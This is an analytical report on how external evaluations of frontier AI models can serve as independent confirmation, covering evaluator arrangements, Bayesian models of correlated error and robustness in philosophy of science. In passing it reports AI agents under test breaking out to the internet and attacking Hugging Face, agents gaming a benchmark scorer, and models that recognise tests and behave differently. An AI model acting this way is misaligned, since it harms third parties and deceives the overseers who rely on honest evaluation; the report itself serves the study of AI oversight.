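# Institutional designs that would make external AI assessments count as independent confirmation

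## Who assesses AI models from outside, and on what terms

An external assessment of an AI model is a test, audit or review by a person or body (the evaluator) outside the company that trained the model (the developer). Most such assessments concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and a few dangers: help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, and models that act against the wishes of the people running them. Developers test for these dangers themselves, and evaluators assess the models so that governments, customers and the public need not rely on the developer's word alone. When an evaluator reaches the same result as the developer, readers tend to take the agreement as confirmation. How much it confirms depends on how likely the evaluator was to catch the developer's mistakes rather than repeat them, which depends a good deal on the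 terms on which the evaluator works.

### How a model comes to be tested

Developers first test their models internally. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among its member developers, describes two stages. Internal teams first measure whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names four areas of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

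A low score on a capability test may mean that the model can't do the task or that the testers asked badly. To rule out the second explanation, testers use a process called elicitation. They vary the prompts, give the model tools and more attempts, and sometimes train it further on the task. They also remove safeguards, because they can learn little about how much virology a model could teach if it refuses every question about viruses. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes "helpful-only" models, which are trained to answer any request, and says the company gives some outside experts access to them. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and trained it towards harmful uses to estimate the worst that a malicious user could get out of it.

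The model under test also keeps changing. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and a developer's staff may be using one long before the public gets a later one. OpenAI writes that it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend), describes less access across the field. According to its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), evaluators until recently often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. That is too late to catch harm from a model the company is already using internally. Testing only the final checkpoint also leaves out the monitoring and procedures around the model, on which many risks depend as much as on the model itself.

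The public learns the results mainly from two kinds of document, both written by the developer. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests, the scores and the safeguards. A risk report is broader and argues how much danger the developer's models pose at a given date. Outside evaluators sometimes publish their own reports, but many readers will see their findings only as a summary in the system card.

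### Four arrangements

Arrangements between developers and evaluators vary a great deal in detail, but four types cover most of them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator sees | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned work | The developer | The developer, unless the evaluator declines | Versions from before release, some without safeguards | The evaluator, once the developer approves; the developer, in the system card |
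| Embedded evaluators | The developer, in some cases down to individual staff | Differs between agreements | Internal models, records and staff, within agreed limits | The evaluator, subject to redactions |
| Government institutes | The state | The state | Models with safeguards off, where the developer cooperates | The institute |
| Testing released models without help | The evaluator itself | The evaluator's own funders | What any customer sees | The evaluator |

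The best-known evaluators that work on commission are small and specialised. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well AI agents can carry out long tasks on their own. SecureBio runs a test of practical virology, Irregular tests hacking skills, and Apollo looks for scheming. OpenAI's published terms give a fair idea of what such evaluators sign. They accept a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, which OpenAI says is for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The sample contract treats the outputs of unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information, so evaluators can't freely release their own results from those models. OpenAI offers to pay every evaluator, never on condition of a particular result, and some decline. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access. Its money comes from foundations,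 individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. Commissioned work is therefore not always paid, but in either case the developer chooses the evaluator and decides what to show it.

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them as having access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training and question the staff who make decisions about it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. SecureBio and Accenture, a consultancy working under contract, are also evaluators there. Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions test organisational independence, but an evaluator that meets them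 could still make the same technical mistake as Anthropic's own staff.

Embedded evaluators negotiate how much they get to see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot that followed looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four participants in November: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

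Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one of these agreements in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff approved individually by OpenAI may examine a handful of models, at least one of them purely internal, along with selected alignment tests and a large number of transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can ask for more, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce may tell the public what it asked for and did not get. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and desks. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and nothing about internal-only models may appear in it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version.

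The other three agreements differ. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months and has likewise secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its work. Because Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangement to contract work. That comparison seems right, and it is a reason to look at the terms of an assessment before giving weight to the label "embedded".

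Government institutes are publicly funded and answer to a ministry or department. The two most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers can give them model configurations that no customer gets. In an August 2026 account of incidents during outside tests, OpenAI describes the British institute running simulated network attacks with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, to measure what the model could do without them. OpenAI lists its work with both institutes among its collaborations with external experts, which suggests that even a public body may depend on a company's willingness to take part.

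The last arrangement needs no one's permission, because anyone can buy access to a released model and test it. METR does this alongside its work inside companies. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports its tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research. The US centre has tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose weights are free to download. The evaluator chooses the tests and publishes the results. But the safeguards usually stay on, the model's raw reasoning is often hidden, and any problems are found only after the release.

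### Testing a model and reviewing the developer's evidence

"External assessment" covers two activities that help a reader seeking confirmation in quite different ways. An evaluator may run tests and produce new results, or may read the developer's results and judge whether they support the developer's conclusion. Buck, a researcher at Redwood who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong, calls these "fact generation" and "evidence analysis" and finds it odd that well-known papers on AI auditing don't distinguish them. The dangerous-capability tests run by METR and the UK institute are fact generation, while METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk is evidence analysis.

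Only new tests amount to a second measurement. Suppose a developer's model scored 20% on a task because the prompts were poor, and better prompts would have raised the score to 60%. An evaluator that runs its own test might get the higher score. A reviewer who sees only the developer's result may suspect the prompts, and a good one often will, but has no other score to compare with it.

The Frontier Model Forum separates "robustness" assessments, in which evaluators apply their own methods, from "confirmation", which includes reviewing a test's design, reviewing the whole argument from results to conclusion, and re-running the developer's tests. This report classes re-running separately from the two kinds of review because it produces new results. According to the forum, re-running often exposes coding errors or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording. But an evaluator who uses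 the developer's prompts and scoring rules also inherits any flaws in them. A design review can find that a test measures the wrong thing, but it cannot catch errors that appear only when the test runs.

A review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows the difference between checking a developer's argument and independently confirming its conclusion. The report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) found the argument inadequate. A survey of how staff used the model had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests of the model, and the absence of public reports of the model automating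 any key field, supported the conclusion. Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would hide that its review of the argument produced criticism and that the support came from other evidence.

Outside reviewers can see a great deal that the public cannot. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on material from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions. Wider access can also lead reviewers to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Even so, much of METR's evidence was the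 company's own data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from the same high-access exercise, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public had less to go on than METR did.

There are decent reasons for outsiders to review a developer's tests rather than run their own. OpenAI asked outsiders only to review its worst-case training of gpt-oss because few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and skill to repeat it. Buck suspects that outsiders should generate only a small part of the relevant facts in the period of greatest risk. If so, most external assessment will be review, and second measurements will stay scarce. Review is also difficult. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers seldom make structured claims that anyone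 could cleanly verify, and that the field has no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

Embedded evaluators may review a developer's tests, run their own, or do both. Transluce's pilot is chiefly a review of OpenAI's internal tests, though Transluce may run some of its own. Under the plan that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities within one large training run and conduct its own elicitation experiments there, which is much closer to a second measurement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, combined both activities.

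### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing a test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counted more than 17,000 separate actions they took there over a weekend. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this, since the trouble arose much earlier in development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators, with the right to publish, inside frontier companies, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* for *Scientific American*. Other developers made similar promises that month, according to Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, also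 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

More outside assessments will therefore appear, and many will probably agree with the developer. When an evaluator and a developer agree, they may both be right, or the same thing may have misled them both. Five changes to the terms of assessment might make such shared error rarer: a legal right of access to models, government-held test sets, evaluators assigned by someone other than the developer, funding that does not come directly from the developer, and freedom to publish. Which sources of shared error would each change remove, leave in place, or add?

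## When a second assessment adds evidence to the first

Suppose a developer tests a model and reports that it has no dangerous capability, and an evaluator then tests the same model and reports the same. The evaluator's report is independent confirmation if it meets two conditions. First, the evaluator must be more likely to report this when the capability is absent than when it is present. Second, whether or not the model has the capability, the evaluator must be just as likely to be right when the developer is wrong as when the developer is right.

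Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, write the latter condition as two equations. H stands for the claim, E1 and E2 for the two reports, and the upright bar for "given":

P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H)

P(E1 and E2 | not H) = P(E1 | not H) × P(E2 | not H)

The words "given the truth" matter because competent assessors will often agree simply by both being right. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to be wrong in the same cases.

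### A worked example

Suppose a developer gives a clear report ("no dangerous capability") with probability 0.9 if the capability is absent and 0.3 if it is present. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a clear report supports the claim, is 0.9/0.3 = 3. A reader multiplies their prior odds on the claim by this ratio, so even odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

An evaluator with the same error rates then gives a clear report too. If the two sets of errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 9, and the reader can be 90% confident that the capability is absent. But suppose the evaluator repeats the developer's result half the time and runs a separate test the other half. The probability that both reports are clear is then 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.855 if the capability is absent, and 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.195 if it is present. The combined ratio drops to about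 4.4.

| The evaluator repeats the developer's result | Both clear, capability absent | Both clear, capability present | Likelihood ratio | Probability of absence, from an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.81 | 0.09 | 9 | 90% |
| Half the time | 0.855 | 0.195 | 4.4 | 81% |
| Always | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% |

An evaluator who repeats the developer's result half the time provides less than half the evidence that an independent evaluator would. The evaluator's clear report multiplies the odds by 3 when it is independent, but by only 1.46 when it is half repetition. On a logarithmic scale, where the weights of independent reports add up, the half-repeated report has about a third of the weight of the independent one. The repetition needn't be deliberate, since an evaluator who runs the developer's flawed test in good faith will reproduce the flaw.

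In the same example, when the capability is present and the developer has missed it, an independent evaluator finds it 70% of the time. An evaluator that repeats the developer's result half the time finds it 35% of the time, and one that always repeats the developer's result never finds it.

Readers can't tell whether two assessors' errors are linked from how often the assessors agree. With an even prior, a reader expects a clear report from the independent evaluator with probability 60%. After the developer reports clear, that probability rises to 75%, only because the capability is now less likely. To detect linked errors, someone has to find out the truth another way and count how often both assessors missed it.

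### What five assessments are worth

Statisticians have a convenient summary for larger groups. Take n assessments that each produce a score with the same amount of random error, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two, from 0 (unconnected) to 1 (identical). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance of the error, a measure of its spread, by n. Correlation shrinks that divisor to

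n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which is the effective number of assessments. Five assessments with ρ = 0.5 are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. Reducing ρ to 0.1 would make the same five assessments worth about 3.6. A government with money for a sixth evaluator might do better to spend it on making the existing five less alike.

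The formula is exact for averaged scores but only a rough guide for reports that give a clear or not-clear result. For two reports, repeating half the time amounts to ρ = 0.5, so the pair is equivalent to 1.33 independent reports. The likelihood ratio is then 3 raised to that power, or 4.3, which is close to the 4.4 in the table. With five reports, the pattern of dependence also matters. If all five evaluators reissue a single result half the time and work separately otherwise, five clear reports have a likelihood ratio of about 4.9, while the formula gives 6.2. Five fully independent clear reports would have a ratio of 243.

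### Robustness and its counterfeits

Philosophers of science have debated this kind of inference for decades, usually under the name robustness. A result is robust if several different methods all produce it. Wimsatt (1981) gave the basic argument in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. If each of m methods fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, they all fail together with probability p^m. That is why a miss rate of 0.3 became 0.09 for two evaluators. He contrasts this with a long chain of reasoning, where each added step is another chance for error.

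Wimsatt also saw that results can seem robust when they aren't, because people may presume independence on thin evidence. His main case is a set of twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour some groups of organisms over others. Almost all of them implied that group selection would rarely matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade ran experiments on flour beetles and found that group selection could overpower selection among individuals. When he re-examined the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model used at least three of them, and five models used all five. The modellers shared a habit of simplification. A bias towards one conclusion can't easily explain the pattern, because some of them were sympathetic to group selection and others were sceptical.

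Stegenga and Menon describe a similar case from microscopy. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using electron and light microscopes saw a new structure, the mesosome, in bacteria, and they later saw it in several species. Most scientists now think it was an artefact of how the biologists prepared their samples, so the different instruments had examined material that the same faulty procedure had already altered.

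Assessments that share a step can still reach a true conclusion. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty used six kinds of evidence to argue that DNA was the substance that could transform one type of bacterium into another. Critics objected that all six relied on the same purified sample, which might have contained traces of protein. The objection was fair, because the six agreeing results were weaker evidence than they appeared to be, but the conclusion was right. A shared assumption adds no real chance of a joint error if it is practically certain, as basic optics is for two microscopes. Two AI evaluators can therefore both rely on arithmetic, but they should worry about relying on the same untested belief about how to bring out a model's best performance.

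Fitelson (2001), in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, gave a more exact definition of independence. Two pieces of evidence are independent regarding a claim if each supports it just as much whether or not one already has the other. Whether they meet this condition depends on how support is measured. In the worked example, the developer's clear report adds 25 percentage points and the independent evaluator's adds only 15, but each multiplies the odds by 3. Measured by the likelihood ratio, the evaluator's report therefore gives as much support after the developer's as it would alone. If the evaluator's report is half repetition, its ratio falls from 3 to 1.46.

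Using different methods is not enough to guarantee this. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective who thinks a murderer is equally likely to come from La Jolla or from elsewhere. Blond hair at the scene points to La Jolla, because 60% of the suspects from there are blond, against 40% of the others. Type A blood points the same way, with the same percentages. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, against 40% of the others, so the two clues together point away from La Jolla, even though the laboratory methods for hair and blood have nothing in common. Stegenga and Menon admit that such cases are contrived, and nobody has shown that they are common in AI testing. But they do show why the definition concerns probabilities rather than differences in equipment.

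### Can one source confirm more than two?

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) proves that favourable results from separate sources sometimes support a claim less than repeated favourable results from one source. In the paper's model, an instrument is either fully reliable or a randomiser, which ignores the facts and gives a favourable result with fixed probability a. The scientist doesn't know which it is and assigns probability r to its being reliable. Two favourable results from one instrument then support the claim more than one favourable result from each of two instruments whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is greater than 0.5.

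If r = 0.2 and a = 0.2, and the instruments test the claim directly, one favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Two favourable results from separate instruments give 5.06, but two from the same instrument give 7.25. A randomiser would produce two favourable results in a row only 4% of the time, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument works, which makes both results more credible. Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second favourable result can lower confidence in a hypothesis. This can happen when an untrusted instrument gives favourable results on two different consequences of the hypothesis, because it starts to look like an instrument that gives favourable results whatever it tests.

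Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that faulty instruments seldom err at random. Running the same misleading calculation twice gives the same misleading answer. Claveau therefore replaced the randomiser with a biased source, which always errs in the same direction. With the numbers above, two results from separate sources still give a ratio of 5.06, but a second result from the same source adds nothing, so the ratio stays at 2.25. In this version, full independence always gives stronger confirmation than full dependence.

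AI tests have both kinds of fault. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so rerunning a benchmark can expose a lucky or unlucky sample, but it won't expose a wrong answer key or a filter that blocks every relevant answer. Claveau's objection therefore seems the more important one for dangerous-capability tests, where the main fear is that something systematically hides what the model can do.

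Even Claveau's version has exceptions. When independence is a matter of degree, more of it can reduce confirmation, but only if a source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Later philosophers have contested both the figure and the way he measures partial independence. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, conclude more generally that the value of consistent results depends on how one thinks the sources fail. None of this gives a developer much reason to prefer repeating its own test, because if an assessor is so untrustworthy that the exceptions apply, it is better to replace it than to ask it again.

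Claveau's example from physics also shows that partial independence can be enough. In 2011 the OPERA team reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Another team, ICARUS, used a different detector to measure neutrinos from the same CERN beam. A fault in the beam could have misled both teams, but the actual fault was in OPERA's detector.

### Which differences matter

Schupbach (2018) argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that philosophers have put too much weight on independence. The paper discusses the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown first suspected that the motion was peculiar to that species, so he tried the pollen of others. He then tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause. The experiments were nearly identical and could have failed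 for many of the same reasons, but they were still a good sequence because each could eliminate an explanation that the earlier ones had not ruled out.

Schupbach's criticism applies to the equation for the case in which the claim is false. A claim can be false in several ways, and some of them may fool every assessor. Suppose a dangerous capability, when present, is easy to bring out in half of models and hard in the other half. Two evaluators who use similar methods each miss it 10% of the time in the easy models and 50% of the time in the hard ones, so each has an overall miss rate of 30%. Even if the evaluators never communicate, they both miss it 13% of the time, where independence would give 9%, and two clear reports have a ratio of 6.2 instead of 9.

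If the second evaluator instead uses a method with the opposite strengths, missing 50% in the models that are easy for the first and 10% in the hard ones, its overall miss rate is unchanged, but the probability that both miss falls to 0.05. If their false alarms remain independent, two clear reports now have a likelihood ratio of 16.2 and raise an even prior to 94%. An assessor can therefore add more evidence than independence would provide by choosing a test that is strong where the existing one is weak, which illustrates Schupbach's point numerically. When considering a proposed external assessment, it is useful to ask whether it would have come out differently if the developer's clear result were wrong for a particular reason.

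### No ties, but the same evidence

Stegenga and Menon concede that scientists often can't tell whether conditional independence holds, because they would have to know the probabilities involved. AI evaluators have the same problem, since nobody knows how often a given evaluator misses a capability, let alone how often the evaluator and a developer both miss it. Organisational independence is much easier to check, because ownership, payments and contracts leave records, and people are tempted to treat it as a substitute for conditional independence. Some hard cases show how much the two can differ.

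Suppose a regulator with no financial ties or obligations to a developer runs the developer's own benchmark through the developer's public interface and gets the same score. This is good evidence that the developer reported its score honestly and that its software worked, but weak evidence that the model lacks the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. If the questions test the wrong skill, or the interface blocks the answers, the regulator will make the same mistake as the developer. As Stegenga and Menon stress, independence is always relative to a claim. The same assessment can be nearly independent for one claim and nearly a repetition for another.

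Reviews of a developer's own report are a milder case. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low risk of autonomous actions leading to catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR, which it called independent. METR's reviewers had no Anthropic manager to please, which removes one reason to go easy on an argument. But both sets of reviewers judged the same report, and reviewing a report does not in itself produce a second measurement.

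A rival company is almost the opposite of the regulator. In early summer 2025, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. A summary titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* describes how each company used its own internal tests, with some safeguards switched off. The tests used simulated scenarios to look for behaviors such as sabotage, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and flattery of users. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned. o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse.

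A direct competitor gains from finding faults, though in a mutual exercise it may also be lenient in the hope of lenient treatment. Its evidence is still more separate from the developer's than the regulator's was, because OpenAI and Anthropic shared no benchmark that could carry a mistake in OpenAI's test questions into Anthropic's results. An evaluator eager to find faults also seldom clears a faulty model, so its clear reports are stronger evidence, although its alarms are weaker.

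In the 2025 exercise, the companies wanted to learn what kinds of unwanted behaviour the models were prone to. OpenAI said that the tests were not full-scale threat models, so a good result did not confirm that a model lacked a dangerous capability. Anthropic's researchers called the science of such tests new and far from mature, so both companies may have misunderstood the same thing. The closest result to independent confirmation was a pattern that appeared in both sets of tests. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. This agreement is limited, because o4-mini, a reasoning model, was also among the models more willing to help with misuse.

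An evaluator with ties to the developer could still provide separate evidence. If a developer asked a second internal team to write its own tests without seeing the first team's, the two teams would share an employer and an interest in a quick release, but not a benchmark. They might catch each other's technical errors better than the regulator would. They would be less reliable at catching errors caused by commercial pressure, so the developer would still need an outside evaluator for those.

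### Accuracy and disagreement

An evaluator who decides by coin toss makes errors unrelated to the developer's, but the evaluator's agreement is worthless as evidence because a model with the capability is as likely to be cleared as a model without it. An evaluator who clears every model is no better, and will agree with every developer who reports that the capability is absent. Neither evaluator can provide independent confirmation, which by definition requires each report to be evidence by itself.

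Less extreme cases involve a trade-off between independence and access. Suppose a fully independent evaluator has poor access to the model and so misses a present capability 70% of the time. Its clear report has a ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and together with the developer's report it raises the probability that the capability is absent from 50% to 79%. The evaluator that repeated the developer half the time, but otherwise tested well, raised it to 81%. A slightly compromised evaluator with good access can therefore be worth more than a fully independent one with poor access. Improving the developer's own test may be worth as much as either. If better elicitation cut the developer's miss rate from 0.3 to 0.1, its clear report alone would have a ratio of 9, the same as two independent reports at the old rate. Scientists sometimes weigh evidence this way. Stegenga and Menon cite Robert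 Hudson's view that a single method biologists considered more reliable did more to settle the mesosome question than agreement among methods.

When a developer and an evaluator disagree about the same version of a model under the same conditions, at least one of them is wrong. In the worked example, the evaluator reports a capability with probability 0.7 if it is present and 0.1 if it is absent, so its report favours presence by 7 to 1. The developer's report that the capability is absent favours absence by 3 to 1. Together, the two reports leave a 70% chance that the capability is present. This figure holds even if the evaluator sometimes repeats the developer's result, because a disagreement can only occur when the evaluator has done its own work. The risk of repetition is therefore a reason to discount agreement between linked assessors, but not disagreement.

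Disagreements between assessors should not be settled by counting votes. If one evaluator gets a model to carry out a dangerous task and others can check the result, the model can do it, however many assessors failed to get it to. Many disagreements are less clear-cut, and some are only apparent, as when one assessor tested with safeguards on and another with them off. But not every disagreement should be explained away as a difference in test conditions. During the mesosome episode, according to one historian whom Stegenga and Menon cite, biologists treated agreeing results as support and attributed conflicting ones to differences in experimental set-up.

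Wimsatt recommends using mismatches to recalibrate the instruments. If an evaluator's prompts get a much higher score from a model than the developer's did, the developer should correct that score and re-examine the other models it cleared with its own prompts.

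## How developers and evaluators come to share errors

Evaluators rarely copy a developer's result outright. More often, something in the arrangement leads both of them to the same wrong answer, or lets readers see only the answers that agree. The table lists eight such features, called correlation sources. Five are inputs that the two assessments share. The other three are payment, which puts pressure on the evaluator, and control over who evaluates and over what gets published, which both filter the results that reach readers. A "reassuring" error makes a dangerous model look safe, and an "alarming" error makes a safe model look dangerous.

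| Correlation source | Definition | Likely direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Information and access | The evaluator works from models, records and explanations that the developer supplies | Mostly reassuring |
| Test items | Both assessors use the same questions, tasks or answer key | Either, depending on the flaw |
| Methods and tools | Both use the same ways of prompting, running or marking a test | Reassuring if elicitation is weak, alarming if marking is lax |
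| People | Both draw their staff from the same small group | Either for shared beliefs, reassuring for shared loyalties |
| Model behaviour | The model misleads both assessors in the same way | Mostly reassuring |
| Payment | The evaluator's income depends on the developer | Reassuring |
| Choice of evaluator | The developer decides who assesses it | Reassuring |
| Control of publication | The developer can edit, delay or withhold the results | Reassuring |

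### Shared inputs

If a developer never logged some kind of behaviour, or left the relevant records out of the material it handed over, neither its own assessment nor the evaluator's will find it. Missing information can also cause false alarms, for example when an evaluator doesn't know about a safeguard. But the developer knows about the safeguard and won't make the same mistake, so the errors that both make for lack of information are mostly falsely reassuring. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits on four levels, partly by how much the auditor must take on trust. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

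Test items can make a model's score too low or too high. ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, asks an AI agent to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Some of these are probably impossible, which lowers a model's score whoever runs the test. Contamination, the presence of questions or answers in the training data, makes a model look more capable than it is. In a test of good behaviour, it can make the model look safer.

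Two assessors can write separate tasks and still make the same mistake in running or marking them. If both give the model clumsy tools or too few attempts, they will underestimate it, while lax marking will make them overestimate it. Agents taking ExploitGym at OpenAI worked out how to calculate the flags without using the intended flaw. They could have got full marks by submitting those flags, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. An evaluator who wrote new tasks but kept the same flag system and scorer would have had the same loophole.

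Developers and evaluators also recruit from the same small field. People who learned the work in the same places tend to share beliefs about which dangers are realistic and which tests are good enough, and those beliefs can lead them to overestimate or underestimate risk. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer, or has friends there, also has a reason to err in its favour. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction. Their author list includes staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which gives some idea of how small the field is.

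The fifth shared input is the model's own behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave better or show less ability than it does in ordinary use, and it may do so as readily for a government institute as for its developer. Changing the evaluator doesn't help unless the new evaluator's tests are harder to recognise.

### Pressure and filters

An evaluator who depends on a developer's money may run a good test and then soften the result. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that selling services to a developer can create a similar conflict of interest. In the worked example, two independent clear reports have a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose that an evaluator who finds a capability, knowing that the developer reported none, also reports none one time in five. Two clear reports then have a ratio of only 6.3. The evaluator is more likely to be wrong when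 the developer is, even though it has copied nothing.

A developer that chooses its evaluator can pick one with a lenient record, a practice known as evaluator shopping. It may also innocently pick one whose methods resemble its own, which worsens the problem of shared inputs. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent evaluator shopping. They also observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

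A developer that controls publication can mislead readers even if every evaluator is competent and honest. Suppose a developer commissions three evaluators with the error rates of the worked example and fully independent errors, and publishes one clear report if it receives any. It will have a clear report to publish with probability 0.999 if the capability is absent and 0.657 if it is present. That report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but a reader who doesn't know about the other two evaluators will assume 3.

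### Why removing one source may gain little

The copying model from the worked example extends easily to several shared inputs. Suppose that each of the five has a probability of 0.3 of turning the evaluator's report into a copy of the developer's, independently of the other four. The evaluator works separately only if none of them does so, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If s is the probability that the evaluator works separately, two clear reports have a likelihood ratio of

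3 × (1 − 0.1s) / (1 − 0.7s)

With all five inputs shared, this comes to about 3.3, hardly more than the 3 that the developer's report provides by itself.

| Shared inputs remaining | Evaluator works separately | Likelihood ratio of two clear reports | Probability of absence, from an even prior | Evaluator catches a capability the developer missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 3.3 | 77% | 12% |
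| 4 | 24% | 3.5 | 78% | 17% |
| 3 | 34% | 3.8 | 79% | 24% |
| 2 | 49% | 4.3 | 81% | 34% |
| 1 | 70% | 5.5 | 85% | 49% |
| 0 | 100% | 9 | 90% | 70% |

Removing one source raises the ratio only to 3.5, because the other four still produce a copy most of the time. Removing four raises it to 5.5. On a logarithmic scale, removing the fifth increases the ratio about as much as removing the first four together. A sound reform that addresses only one source may therefore still leave agreement as weak evidence.

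The last column is more encouraging because each removal raises the evaluator's chance of catching a missed capability by more than two-fifths. The first raises it from 12% to 17%. If the capability could cause a disaster, that gain may justify the reform, even though it should hardly change how much readers trust a clear report.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often any of these inputs makes an evaluator repeat a developer's error. The model assumes that the five inputs are equally strong, that they act independently, and that each either produces an exact copy of the error or has no effect. It leaves out payment and the two filters.

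The ratio depends heavily on some of these assumptions. Suppose one input produces a copy with probability 0.9 and the other four with probability 0.1 each. Removing the strong input raises the ratio from 3.1 to 5.2, while removing a weak one leaves it at 3.1. If all five inputs instead produce copies in exactly the same 30% of cases, the ratio starts at 5.5 and stays there until the last input is removed. Knowing which input is strongest and which ones overlap would therefore help in choosing a reform.

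### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

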